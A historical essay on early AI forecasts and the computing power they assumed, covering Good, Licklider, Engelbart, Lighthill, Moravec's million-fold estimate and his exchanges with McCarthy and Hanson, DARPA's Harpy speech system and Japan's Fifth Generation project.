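Good thought memory was less of a problem than finding things in it. He wrote that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already store that many. He considered the brain's ability to recall the right one easily almost magical, and thought this too would probably need parallel processing. Connecting so many parts would also be difficult, so he proposed that many of them carry tiny short-range radios. Tuning two radios to the same frequency would connect two artificial neurons, and tuning them more accurately would strengthen the connection.

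Good also raised an objection to his own argument, which was that the brain's cells are unreliable, so it may do far more operations than a computer made of reliable parts would need. He thought it just possible that an ordinary machine would be enough, although he considered it a great waste that only a few of its components would be active at any moment. No one in 1965 could say how much of the brain's activity was redundant, so his figure of 5,000 depended on an assumption he could not check.

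Money was a larger obstacle. Good estimated that simulating a whole brain at $10 per artificial neuron would cost about $100 billion. Using an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that. But he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of Keynes's value, and thought even this would be hard to raise before the machine was built. That sum, £100 million or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, would have bought 28 million neurons at his price, less than 0.3% of a brain.

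Good was now more cautious, thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the components also arrived late. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 ran at 80 million pulses per second, and processors that reached a billion did not go on sale until 2000. The argument for parallel machines has held up better than the dates, since today's large language models run on chips that perform thousands of operations at once.

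### Licklider's interval

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people work in close partnership with computers until machines could think alone. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) cited a study group on the US Air Force's future research, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it. The 15 might turn out to be 10 or 500, but he expected them to be the most creative years in history. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future.

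He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. Much of that time went to clerical work, such as plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements to a common scale. A computer could do this work, but not in the way people then used computers. In his example, a commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. A machine a thousand times faster would save the commander less than six minutes out of a week.

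Licklider therefore wanted computers that responded directly to their users. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person, so he proposed that many people share its time. He pictured "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years, connected to one another and to their users by communication lines.

Memory was the part of the plan that most clearly had to wait. Licklider wrote that storing any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, unless things changed markedly, billions of dollars. At about a dollar a bit, the billion digits in Turing's estimate would have cost as much as nearly 600 IBM 704s. The €1,300 laptop of 2014 had memory for 64 times as many digits. Licklider proposed storing only the parts of the literature that could be summarised briefly, leaving the rest in books, and developing cheaper memory that computers could read but not change.

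Shared computers and networks came roughly when Licklider had hoped, but by 1980 there were still no thinking machines of the kind the Air Force group had expected. Licklider had also hoped that the General Problem Solver, a newer program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, would remove some of the restrictions on AI. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but larger problems had too many possibilities for it to handle. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, observes that the work Licklider cited must have felt like rapid progress at the time.

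The table sets the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast made | Expected result | Expected date | Hardware assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | World chess champion, important new theorem, admired music | 1967 | Any large computer of the time | Simon and Newell |
| 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | about 1979 (1972 to 1989) | Units perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells; $100 million | Good |
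| 1960 | Machines that do much military thinking alone | 1980 | – | Air Force study group, in Licklider |
| 1962 | Machine that can design better machines | 1978 | Possibly a brain-like network | Good |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | before 2000 | Probably an ultraparallel network | Good |

### Engelbart and the shrinking of components

Good expected components to become small and cheap, but did not work out why they would. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, took up that question in *Microelectronics and the Art of Similitude*, which he presented at a conference on electronic circuits in 1960. Similitude is the study of how an object's behaviour changes with its size, which engineers use to test model aircraft in wind tunnels.

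The method matters for electronics because different properties change at different rates as components shrink. If engineers halve every dimension of a component, four fit in the area that one used to occupy, but the resistance of each wire doubles because it is half as long and has a quarter of the cross-section. Working through each property this way shows an engineer which parts will still work when they are much smaller and what will go wrong with the others.

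According to a *New York Times* article quoted by pbokelly (2005), in *It's Moore's Law, but Another Had the Idea First*, Engelbart noticed the effect of scaling on computing power before Gordon Moore, the research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Law* also credits Engelbart with predicting that digital technology would become ever smaller and cheaper, and that its spread through society was therefore inevitable. The institute exists to promote his ideas, so its summary is probably neater than his view was in 1960.

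According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line that year through five points showing that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year between 1959 and 1964. Extending the line gave 65,000 components in 1975, sixteen doublings from a single component in 1959. Even if one component could do the work of a nerve cell, matching the number of nerve cells in a brain would have taken about 150,000 of Moore's 1975 chips.

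The physics took longer to settle. The Computer History Museum's *1974* dates the general scaling principles to papers of 1972 by Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead and by Robert Dennard's group at IBM. A 1974 paper by Dennard and his colleagues, which had a profound effect on the industry, showed that if engineers shrink transistors and lower the voltage in proportion, the transistors switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area. So for most of the period in which Good was forecasting, the case that components would keep improving for a long time rested on a few points on a graph and some early calculations. That prediction turned out to be correct, and far more reliable than the forecasts of what programs would do.

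### The Lighthill report and McCarthy's reply

By the early 1970s, the ten years Simon and Newell had allowed were over. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, to review AI as an outsider. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the nervous system, but he was much less impressed by the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots.

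Lighthill attributed the disappointments to one general cause, researchers' failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion. He was concerned with how the work increases as a program's store of knowledge grows. Suppose a program has to find three facts that together solve a problem. With 100 facts there are 161,700 ways to choose three, and with 1,000 facts there are about 166 million. Ten times as much knowledge therefore takes about a thousand times as much work, and if the solution needs five facts, the factor is about 110,000. A method that does well with a small store of facts may be useless with a realistic one. Lighthill thought the successful programs worked because people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He noted that chess programs had reached only the standard of a good amateur, despite calculating far faster than any human player.

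McCarthy argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in London in 1973 and replied in a review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving apart from any application or any brain. He also wrote that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports him, since its fourth topic was the size of a calculation. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote there that trying all possible answers in order was inefficient and that the field needed a theory of how to measure efficiency. But recognising the problem in 1955 did not mean that anyone had solved it by 1973. McCarthy also complained that too many researchers published a program because it did something new, without explaining what it had taught them.

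Neither man thought that faster computers would be enough. With 30 options at each step, even the million-fold speedup that Good had hoped for would let a search look only about four steps further ahead. Wang had gained a speedup of roughly 100 times on an ordinary computer by using a better method, which was practical because it avoided the search altogether. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) later treated intelligence largely as the ability to use knowledge to keep a search small.

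Better hardware still mattered to that approach because knowledge takes up memory. A program on the JOHNNIAC had 655,360 bits for its instructions, heuristics and knowledge. A larger memory would have let researchers store more knowledge, but, as Lighthill argued, they would still have needed a way to find the relevant part without trying every combination.

His explanation fits robots less well. Much of a robot's work is vision, and basic visual processing speeds up in direct proportion to the computer's speed. For that work, a faster computer would have been a good part of the answer to Lighthill's criticism. McCarthy later argued about this with his student Moravec.

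## Moravec's case that computers were a million times too weak, 1974 to 1990

As a graduate student at Stanford, Moravec was trying to make a vehicle drive itself around obstacles using pictures from a television camera. His program estimated the distance to objects by measuring how much they shifted between pictures as the vehicle moved. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that the program calculated only what this task required, but still took several minutes per picture on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. Lighthill had attributed the field's disappointments to the combinatorial explosion, but Moravec attributed them to the computers, which he thought were about a million times too slow.

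Moravec recalled thirty years later that he first wrote up the argument in 1974 and that colleagues thought his estimate horribly pessimistic. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, a long essay dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) compared computers with nervous systems, worked out what it would cost to close the gap, and sketched a machine that could do it.

### The argument from animals and aircraft

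Moravec started from the fact that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and people last shared an ancestor when animals had only a primitive net of nerve cells, yet one octopus on film worked out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. On some learning tests, most birds beat every mammal except the higher primates, using parts of the forebrain that mammals don't have. Moravec thought that if trial and error had produced intelligence several times, engineers could probably produce it too without waiting for a theory of the mind. He put the nervous systems of all near-human animals at about 100 billion cells, compared with a million for a bee and a thousand for a slug.

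Moravec compared AI with flight. Early designers with weak engines found flying "heartbreakingly difficult", but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined the wing after they had some poor aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design a perfect wing because they had no engine. With more computing power, he argued, they could run several crude methods, compare the results and improve the best. Better programs would then help them write the next ones.

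The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft designer can calculate how much thrust a given wing needs, but nobody could calculate how much computing power an unwritten program needed. Moravec instead used the brain as a reference and estimated its computing power in two ways.

### Two estimates of the gap

Moravec based one estimate on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on this picture, such as finding edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so he assumed it performs a thousand operations on every picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so by this estimate the cortex performs 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million points.

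On a PDP-10, one such operation took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points, even when hand-coded in the machine's own instructions. A million points, about 16 times as many, would take 160 seconds. The visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the PDP-10. Moravec then cut the gap to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

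The computer side of this calculation is fairly solid. At about a million instructions a second, a computer executes roughly 160 instructions per point in 160 seconds, close to the 100 per detection that Moravec used in the 1990s. The brain side is much weaker because it assumes that the whole thickness of the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, one operation after another, and in 1976 nobody knew what most of the cortex's layers did.

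The other estimate counted nerve cells, using a measure from information theory. If a machine can move to any of *N* equally likely states in a time *t*, its compute power is log₂*N* / *t*, in bits per second. A rock has none, because its next state is predictable. In one microsecond the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That gives 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. But reordering the instructions often gives the same result, so Moravec subtracted log₂(1,000,000!), about 18.5 million, which left 8.5 million bits a second.

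Moravec assumed the brain had 40 billion nerve cells, although he had just given 100 billion for near-human animals. Each cell could fire or not fire a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits a second. That is 4.7 million times the PDP-10's 8.5 million bits a second, or 1.5 million times the uncorrected 27 million, though Moravec called the ratio "about a million".

Moravec reduced the computer's figure because different sequences can have the same outcome, but he counted every pattern of firing in the brain as different. If many patterns amount to the same thought, the brain's figure should fall as well. Good had faced the same uncertainty in 1965, when he wondered how much of the brain's activity was redundant.

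The gap also depends on how people use the computer, and Moravec gave enough figures to calculate it for several cases on the same PDP-10.

| How the PDP-10 is used | Bits per second | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rewired for a single task | 10^12 | 40 times |
| Hand-written machine instructions, one user | 8.5 × 10^6 | 4.7 million times |
| The same, shared among users | 10^6 | 40 million times |
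| Shared, in a fairly efficient programming language | 10^5 | 400 million times |
| Shared, in a language that the computer translates as it runs | 10^4 | 4 billion times |

By Moravec's own measure, the PDP-10's parts were only about 40 times weaker than a brain. Most of the gap came from organising them as a general-purpose machine that does one thing at a time. He knew this, but kept the general-purpose machine because rewiring it for each new task would take far too long. In 1978 he added that the parts of perhaps a single PDP-10 would be enough to match human vision. Researchers gave up speed for ease of programming, and many of them worked at the level shown in the last row of the table.

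### What a million dollars would buy by 1986

The millionfold gap did not look hopeless, because computers were getting cheaper so quickly. Moravec plotted the price of a transistor, which fell from about $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976 a transistor in a pocket calculator cost a twentieth of a cent. Including gains in speed and reliability, he found that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years.

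Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall faster for a while. He argued that when a component reaches a mass market, its price can drop a hundredfold in five years, as had happened with transistor radios. Manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into washing machines and cars, so he forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold by 1981 and another tenfold by 1986.

The cheapest suitable computer of 1976 was the LSI-11, which cost $1,000 with enough memory when bought in quantity. Moravec rated it somewhat below a PDP-10 and estimated that a million of them, costing $1 billion, would match a human brain. After a thousandfold fall in prices, the same computing power would cost $1 million, about as much as a medium-to-large computer.

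Computer prices fell much more slowly than that. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2001) found that computer performance for a given cost rose by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or about 80-fold per decade. Moravec's later chart, which shows a millionfold rise between 1940 and 1980, implies about 32-fold per decade. His starting price was also too low, since it covered a processor and memory but not disks, a display or other necessary parts. In the mid-1980s, a million dollars bought about a hundred Sun-3 workstations, with a combined speed of 100 MIPS, about one ten-thousandth that of a million PDP-10s.

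By 2004, computing power had reached the price Moravec forecast, eighteen years later than he expected. That year, he reported, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.7 trillion per million dollars, or the power of more than a million PDP-10s. Such computers were not available for robotics, so reaching that price did not test whether the hardware would produce intelligence. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and expected cheap human-equivalent computers around 2030.

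In 2004 Moravec remembered a far more expensive plan, on the scale of the Apollo programme, that would have cost a few billion dollars over about ten years. The two versions are fairly consistent, because the million-dollar version relied on waiting for prices to fall. At 1976 prices, a million small computers would have cost $1 billion, and he expected the network joining them to cost no more than the computers.

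### Connecting a million computers

Much of the 1976 essay is about connecting many computers, because separate ones would be of little use. Moravec adapted a sorting network by the engineer K. E. Batcher. Each processor sends a message marked with a priority and the number of the receiving processor. The network sorts the messages by destination and then by priority, delivers the most urgent message for each processor, and returns the rest to their senders as undelivered.

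Moravec calculated that a message would take one or two microseconds to cross a network of 1,024 processors and three to six microseconds to cross a network of a million, about the time a PDP-10 took for a few instructions. Since any processor could reach any other, the machine could change its pattern of connections with every wave of messages. He wanted to avoid the kind of delays that later slowed his robot program on the Connection Machine's fixed grid.

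He also described how people would program it. One group of processors would do the early stages of vision, another would work out the geometry of the scene, and a third would reason about it in Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. He thought this software only partly worked out, and it was the part that aged worst. According to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Moravec said in an interview that AI was broadly on the track he had predicted. But he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, not neural networks that develop their abilities from data. He also had not expected neural networks to pass the Turing test so soon.

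### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, wrote his objections within about two weeks. They survive in a computer file dated 29 May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought AI's existing ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. Both opinions follow from his belief that the field did not understand what to program.

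McCarthy conceded more to Moravec than either man's later statements suggest. He wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". Moravec's 2004 recollections mention only McCarthy's view that existing computers were sufficient, and McCarthy was still defending that view in 2007.

McCarthy also called it a fallacy to recommend neural networks because animals have them, since engineers can build things that evolution could never reach. He added that he might have misunderstood the passage, and he probably had, because Moravec was explaining why animals evolved nerve cells as well as hormones.

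McCarthy also thought a vision program could ignore much more of a picture than Moravec had assumed when he divided his estimate of 1.6 million by 16 to get 100,000. Moravec's own vehicle is evidence for this. Its program already used only parts of each picture, and if it took three minutes per picture, it would have needed a computer 1,800 times as fast to handle ten pictures a second. That is far less than 100,000 times, although the program did only one narrow job and did it much worse than a person would.

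### One run and many trials

Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the power to run them. McCarthy, in his last and sharpest comment, called this "simply false". He calculated from Moravec's own numbers that a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in about 44 hours, at 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, which McCarthy took to be five times as fast, the job would take about nine hours. So if the brute-force solution existed, Moravec could show it working on a single picture.

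This is a good answer to the claim that the solutions were known. Nobody knew which thousand operations the computer should perform or what to do with the results, and two days of computing would not have shown them. Moravec repeated the claim word for word in his 1978 version, without demonstrating it.

The reply is much weaker against Moravec's other claim, that slow computers made it hard to discover solutions. In 1978 he explained that he could often tell whether a change to his vehicle's program had helped only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Many of his better ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a typical test would have taken days or weeks. One was to take pictures much more often than every two feet of travel. This needed very little extra programming and was almost certain to help, but he couldn't reasonably try it.

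At McCarthy's own figure of 44 hours per picture, testing a brute-force vision program on 20 pictures would take 37 days, and a hundred such tests would take ten years. On a KL-10 at McCarthy's speed, they would still take two years. On a computer 100,000 times as fast as the PDP-10, they would take less than an hour. A researcher still looking for the right program would badly need the faster machine, although it would hardly be needed to prove a program already found.

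*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) lists interview questions that the language model GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. One starts from the point that Moravec's forecasts mostly estimated the compute needed to run a brain-equivalent program, while modern AI often uses enormous amounts of compute in training so that the trained model needs little to run. For example, a PDP-10 doing a million operations a second could produce one token from LLaMa-3.1-405B in nine days if someone kept feeding in the parameters from tape, so McCarthy's kind of demonstration would be possible. Training the model on the same machine would take 1.2 trillion years.

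Moravec's case doesn't prove McCarthy wrong about what a well-programmed PDP-10 could do, since a much more efficient program might exist. A separate question is whether McCarthy was wrong or "right about theory but wrong about scale". Judging by Moravec's modules, he was right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate, but the ideas that replaced them needed more computing power than anyone could have bought that year.

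The vehicle eventually worked. In a letter recommending Moravec to Carnegie Mellon University, McCarthy (1980) wrote that computer scientists had pursued this goal for almost 20 years and that Moravec's program was the first to reach it among ordinary objects. This required carefully optimising programs to run as fast as possible and patiently overcoming problems with equipment built on an extremely low budget. The goal could therefore be reached on the computers McCarthy considered adequate, but only with a good deal of work that a faster computer would have made unnecessary.

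### Why AI computers stayed near 1 MIPS

In 1976 Moravec complained that computers had improved tenfold every five years while AI's results stayed "embarrassingly sparse". He later concluded in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) that AI researchers had not received those improvements. The computers they used had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for several decades, he wrote, because the money available for each machine fell as fast as prices did. The table follows his account, and its last column gives the price-performance of a 1-MIPS machine at each price.

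| Period | Typical computer for AI | Price | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1960s | supercomputer | $10,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1970s | mainframe | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| early 1980s | minicomputer | $100,000 | 0.01 |
| late 1980s | workstation | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Defence money was plentiful after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and declined after the Vietnam War. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) added that as funding shrank, AI researchers bought more computers instead of faster ones. By 1990 most researchers who wanted a computer had one and prices could hardly go lower, so further improvements went into speed. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and more than 100 in 1997.

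He made exceptions for a few activities that kept the use of the largest computers, including oil exploration, intelligence gathering and, most visibly, chess.

Nordhaus's figures support Moravec's account of prices. Average growth of 55% a year for 25 years comes to about 57,000-fold, compared with the 10,000-fold in the table, so prices fell at least as fast as his explanation requires. The flat line at 1 MIPS is harder to confirm, because Moravec described a typical machine for each period and did not survey what laboratories owned. Several other figures suggest that the line should slope upwards.

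Moravec's prices for the 1960s are probably too high. The IBM 704 cost about $1.7 million, and a new PDP-10 cost about half a million. He also told Hanson in 1998 that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer, which is hard to reconcile with $10 million machines. If budgets started nearer $2 million, they fell about 200-fold by the late 1980s, not a thousandfold.

The JOHNNIAC, which ran the Logic Theorist, managed about 0.03 MIPS in the late 1950s, so 1 MIPS was about thirty times the speed of one of the field's first computers. In the late 1970s Stanford's laboratory got a KL-10, which McCarthy thought was five times as fast as its predecessor and Moravec later rated at 1.5 MIPS. Moravec's chart also leaves out sharing. He estimated in 1976 that a user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of its computing power. A researcher with a 1-MIPS workstation in the late 1980s did not have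 to share it, and so had perhaps ten times as much computing power as a colleague ten years earlier.

These corrections reduce the stall but don't eliminate it. By Moravec's figures, the computing power a fixed sum could buy doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that, making it about 100,000 times greater in 1990 than in 1960. The computing power available to AI researchers seems to have grown between tenfold and a few hundredfold.

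According to a profile in The New York Times, limits on computing also held back robots in the 1980s, when Rodney Brooks, who later co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was working on them. Brooks noticed that insects were far more capable than his robots despite having little brainpower, and he decided to copy animals instead of trying to control everything a robot did through code. This seems to support McCarthy, since a better idea helped on the same hardware, though insects may have had at least as much computing power as Brooks did. By Moravec's method of 1976, a bee's million nerve cells are equivalent to a billion bits a second, or about 120 PDP-10s.

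### Pooling computers in fewer hands

In March 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress had depended on the computer of the median researcher or on the fastest computer any researcher could use. If it depended on the median, Hanson argued, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec had to show what the fastest machines were between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

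Moravec answered that very few researchers had used fast computers. Most supercomputers were in the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which broke codes, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision, but it took about five years to get the hardware and software working well enough, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. He had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays, but he couldn't control a robot that way every day because the other users complained that their machines had slowed down. He also blamed McCarthy and others for teaching generations of students that they didn't need more power.

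Moravec calculated that moving the equipment from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times as much computing power, an advantage of about seven years. The political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worthwhile, because a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers would leave each with ten times as much as before.

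The figure of seven years is based on computing power per dollar doubling every year, as it did in the 1990s. When it doubled every two years, as Moravec says it did until 1980, a hundredfold increase took about 13 years. Pooling would therefore have helped more during the stall than his answer suggests, and by his own prices it need not have meant firing anyone. In 1978 he wrote that the largest scientific computers cost around $10 million and were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Twenty laboratories that each had half a million dollars for a PDP-10 could have bought one of these computers together, giving each laboratory the equivalent of five PDP-10s. Half a million dollars was the price of a new PDP-10, so the comparison somewhat overstates the large computer's advantage. The laboratories would also have had to agree to share the machine and use it remotely.

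Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. He supposed that a funder fires some of the researchers and divides their computers among the rest.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Human-level AI possible |
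|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | year 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | year 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | year 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | year 14 |

Firing 99% of the field would bring the date forward by only six years, because each doubling of a researcher's computing saves one year. Moravec gave the remaining researchers the fired researchers' computers but not their salaries. If the salaries were also spent on computing, each of the ten remaining researchers would have about 200 times the original amount, which would save roughly one more year.

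He did not believe the ten could do it. They would have to make in 14 years every discovery that a thousand people would otherwise make in 20. He thought progress depended on many people making small contributions, with luck playing a large part, so more researchers meant more chances of success. He had made the same argument for faster computers in 1978, since a faster machine also lets someone try more things. He now argued that AI needed both many people and a lot of computing for each of them, but he could not use his model to weigh one against the other.

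Hanson said that to work out the best plan, the model needed the number of trials that AI would take, the cost of each one, and a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers could produce with a given amount of computing. Neither man had any of the numbers. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

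Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, if only to prove that a machine could match a person. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people thought it would pay off. Governments had spent on that scale in the 1960s on automatic translation and managing a nuclear war, but he believed computers had then been too weak for any budget to make up the difference. He preferred to wait, because computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to the money spent.

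## Government programmes that planned for faster machines, 1971 to 1993

Moravec preferred to wait until computing became cheaper, but between 1971 and 1993 the American and Japanese governments funded three large AI programmes without waiting. For each programme, the planners specified the abilities they wanted, a deadline, and the computing speed they expected to need, which was far beyond what AI laboratories had. The planners of the American speech programme assumed that a fast enough machine would exist, while those of the two later programmes paid engineers to build one.

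### Speech Understanding Research, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a study group under Newell, one of the designers of the Logic Theorist, recommended a five-year programme on connected speech, which is speech without pauses between words. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) funded it. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints the group's goals. By 1976 a program should understand many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a "highly artificial syntax", and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. It was allowed to take a few times as long as the speech itself on a 100 MIPS machine.

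In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University, took the hardware goal to mean about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A three-second sentence could therefore use 900 million instructions, which would take nine seconds on the assumed machine and fifteen minutes on the 1-MIPS computers most AI researchers had.

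Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system, first demonstrated in September 1976, met the goals with about a tenth of that computing. Its designer, Bruce Lowerre, had it work out every permitted sentence in advance. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar that allows only six sentences, such as "please help me" and "please show us something". A program turns the grammar into a network of words, in which "please" leads only to "help" and "show". It then replaces each word with a diagram of the ways people pronounce it, and applies rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

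Harpy's task was to find documents in response to spoken requests that used a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its network had 15,000 nodes, each representing a speech sound, and took 13 hours to build on a KL-10. Each path from start to end was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence.

To recognise a sentence, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and moved through the network one segment at a time. It scored how well each segment matched the nodes that could come next, and added that score to the total for the best route leading to each node. Then it dropped every route whose total fell too far below the best. It ran faster when one route was clearly ahead than when several scored about equally well, because it had fewer routes to follow.

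This method, beam search, typically matched about 3% of the nodes, or about 450 per segment. If matching accounted for all of Harpy's work, matching every node would have taken about 900 million instructions per second of speech, three times the allowance.

The table compares Harpy with three other systems from the programme. A semantic error is an interpretation that would send the wrong request to the database. The last column shows the average number of words the grammar allowed next, so a higher number means a harder task.

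| System | Test sentences | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech | Possible next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 9% and 26% | 85 | 33 and 46 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 54 | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 124 | 56% | 500 | 196 |

HWIM used 18 times as much computing as Harpy and made 11 times as many errors, but its grammar allowed six times as many words at each point. Hearsay-II is a fairer comparison because the Carnegie Mellon group tested it on the same task as Harpy. Its separate modules for sounds, words and grammar posted their hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler chose which hypothesis to pursue next. Hearsay-II used three times as much computing as Harpy and was less accurate, though the test was small, with only 22 sentences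 from one speaker.

Erman and colleagues give three probable reasons for Harpy's lead. Its search needed so little computation that it could keep doubtful routes for longer. It also had better rules for the sounds between words. And its designers had tuned it far more, partly because test runs took less computing time. On a 1-MIPS computer, a test of 100 sentences averaging 2.6 seconds would take about two hours with Harpy, six with Hearsay-II and 36 with HWIM. Slow machines therefore held the programme back by limiting how often researchers could test designs that needed more computation.

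Harpy came out of such tests. Reddy's group built several "throw-away" systems to see what worked. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. James Baker's Dragon, from 1974, stored all its knowledge in one network and searched every path, which reduced the error rate to 51% but made it five to ten times slower. In his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Lowerre kept a network like Dragon's but searched only a few of the best paths.

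The 100-MIPS machine that the study group had expected by 1976 still did not exist in 1983, when DARPA put the most powerful conventional computers at 30 to 40 MIPS. Only supercomputers reached 100 MIPS, and only on calculations that suited them. The programme still met its target, and Reddy called it "one of the few examples in AI research" of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget.

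Harpy did not lead to general speech understanding, because it could recognise only sentences its designers had put in the network. It also needed about 20 training sentences from each speaker. In a separate test on spoken digits, its word error rate rose from 2% to 7% without tuning for each speaker, and to as much as 11% over the telephone. Reddy (1980), in *Words into action II*, reported that a version on a low-cost minicomputer recognised 98% of words, but only with a restricted vocabulary and sentences limited to one task. Faster computers could have run larger networks, but designers would still have had to specify every sentence a speaker might say.

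### Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982 to 1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and the country's large electronics companies lent it researchers. The planners wanted a new kind of computer that would work by logical reasoning. They expected it to hold conversations and to translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, getting 90% of the translation right and leaving the rest to people.

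They measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is one step in which a program matches a question to a rule or a known fact. Suppose a program knows that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and has a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To confirm that Ann is Carl's grandparent, it applies the rule, then answers the two smaller questions that result by matching each to a fact. That makes three inferences, so a machine running at 3 LIPS would need one second.

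The planners estimated that a conventional computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for one inference, and that the machines of the time managed 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). They aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. Even the lower target would have required 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, the same range that DARPA gave a year later for a vehicle that could navigate by sight.

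ICOT came close to its hardware goal. By 1992 it had several parallel inference machines with hundreds of processors each, and the fastest peaked at about 150 million LIPS. This was above the bottom of the target range but less than a sixth of the top. Engineers usually measured LIPS on very simple programs, such as one that reverses a list, and harder programs ran more slowly.

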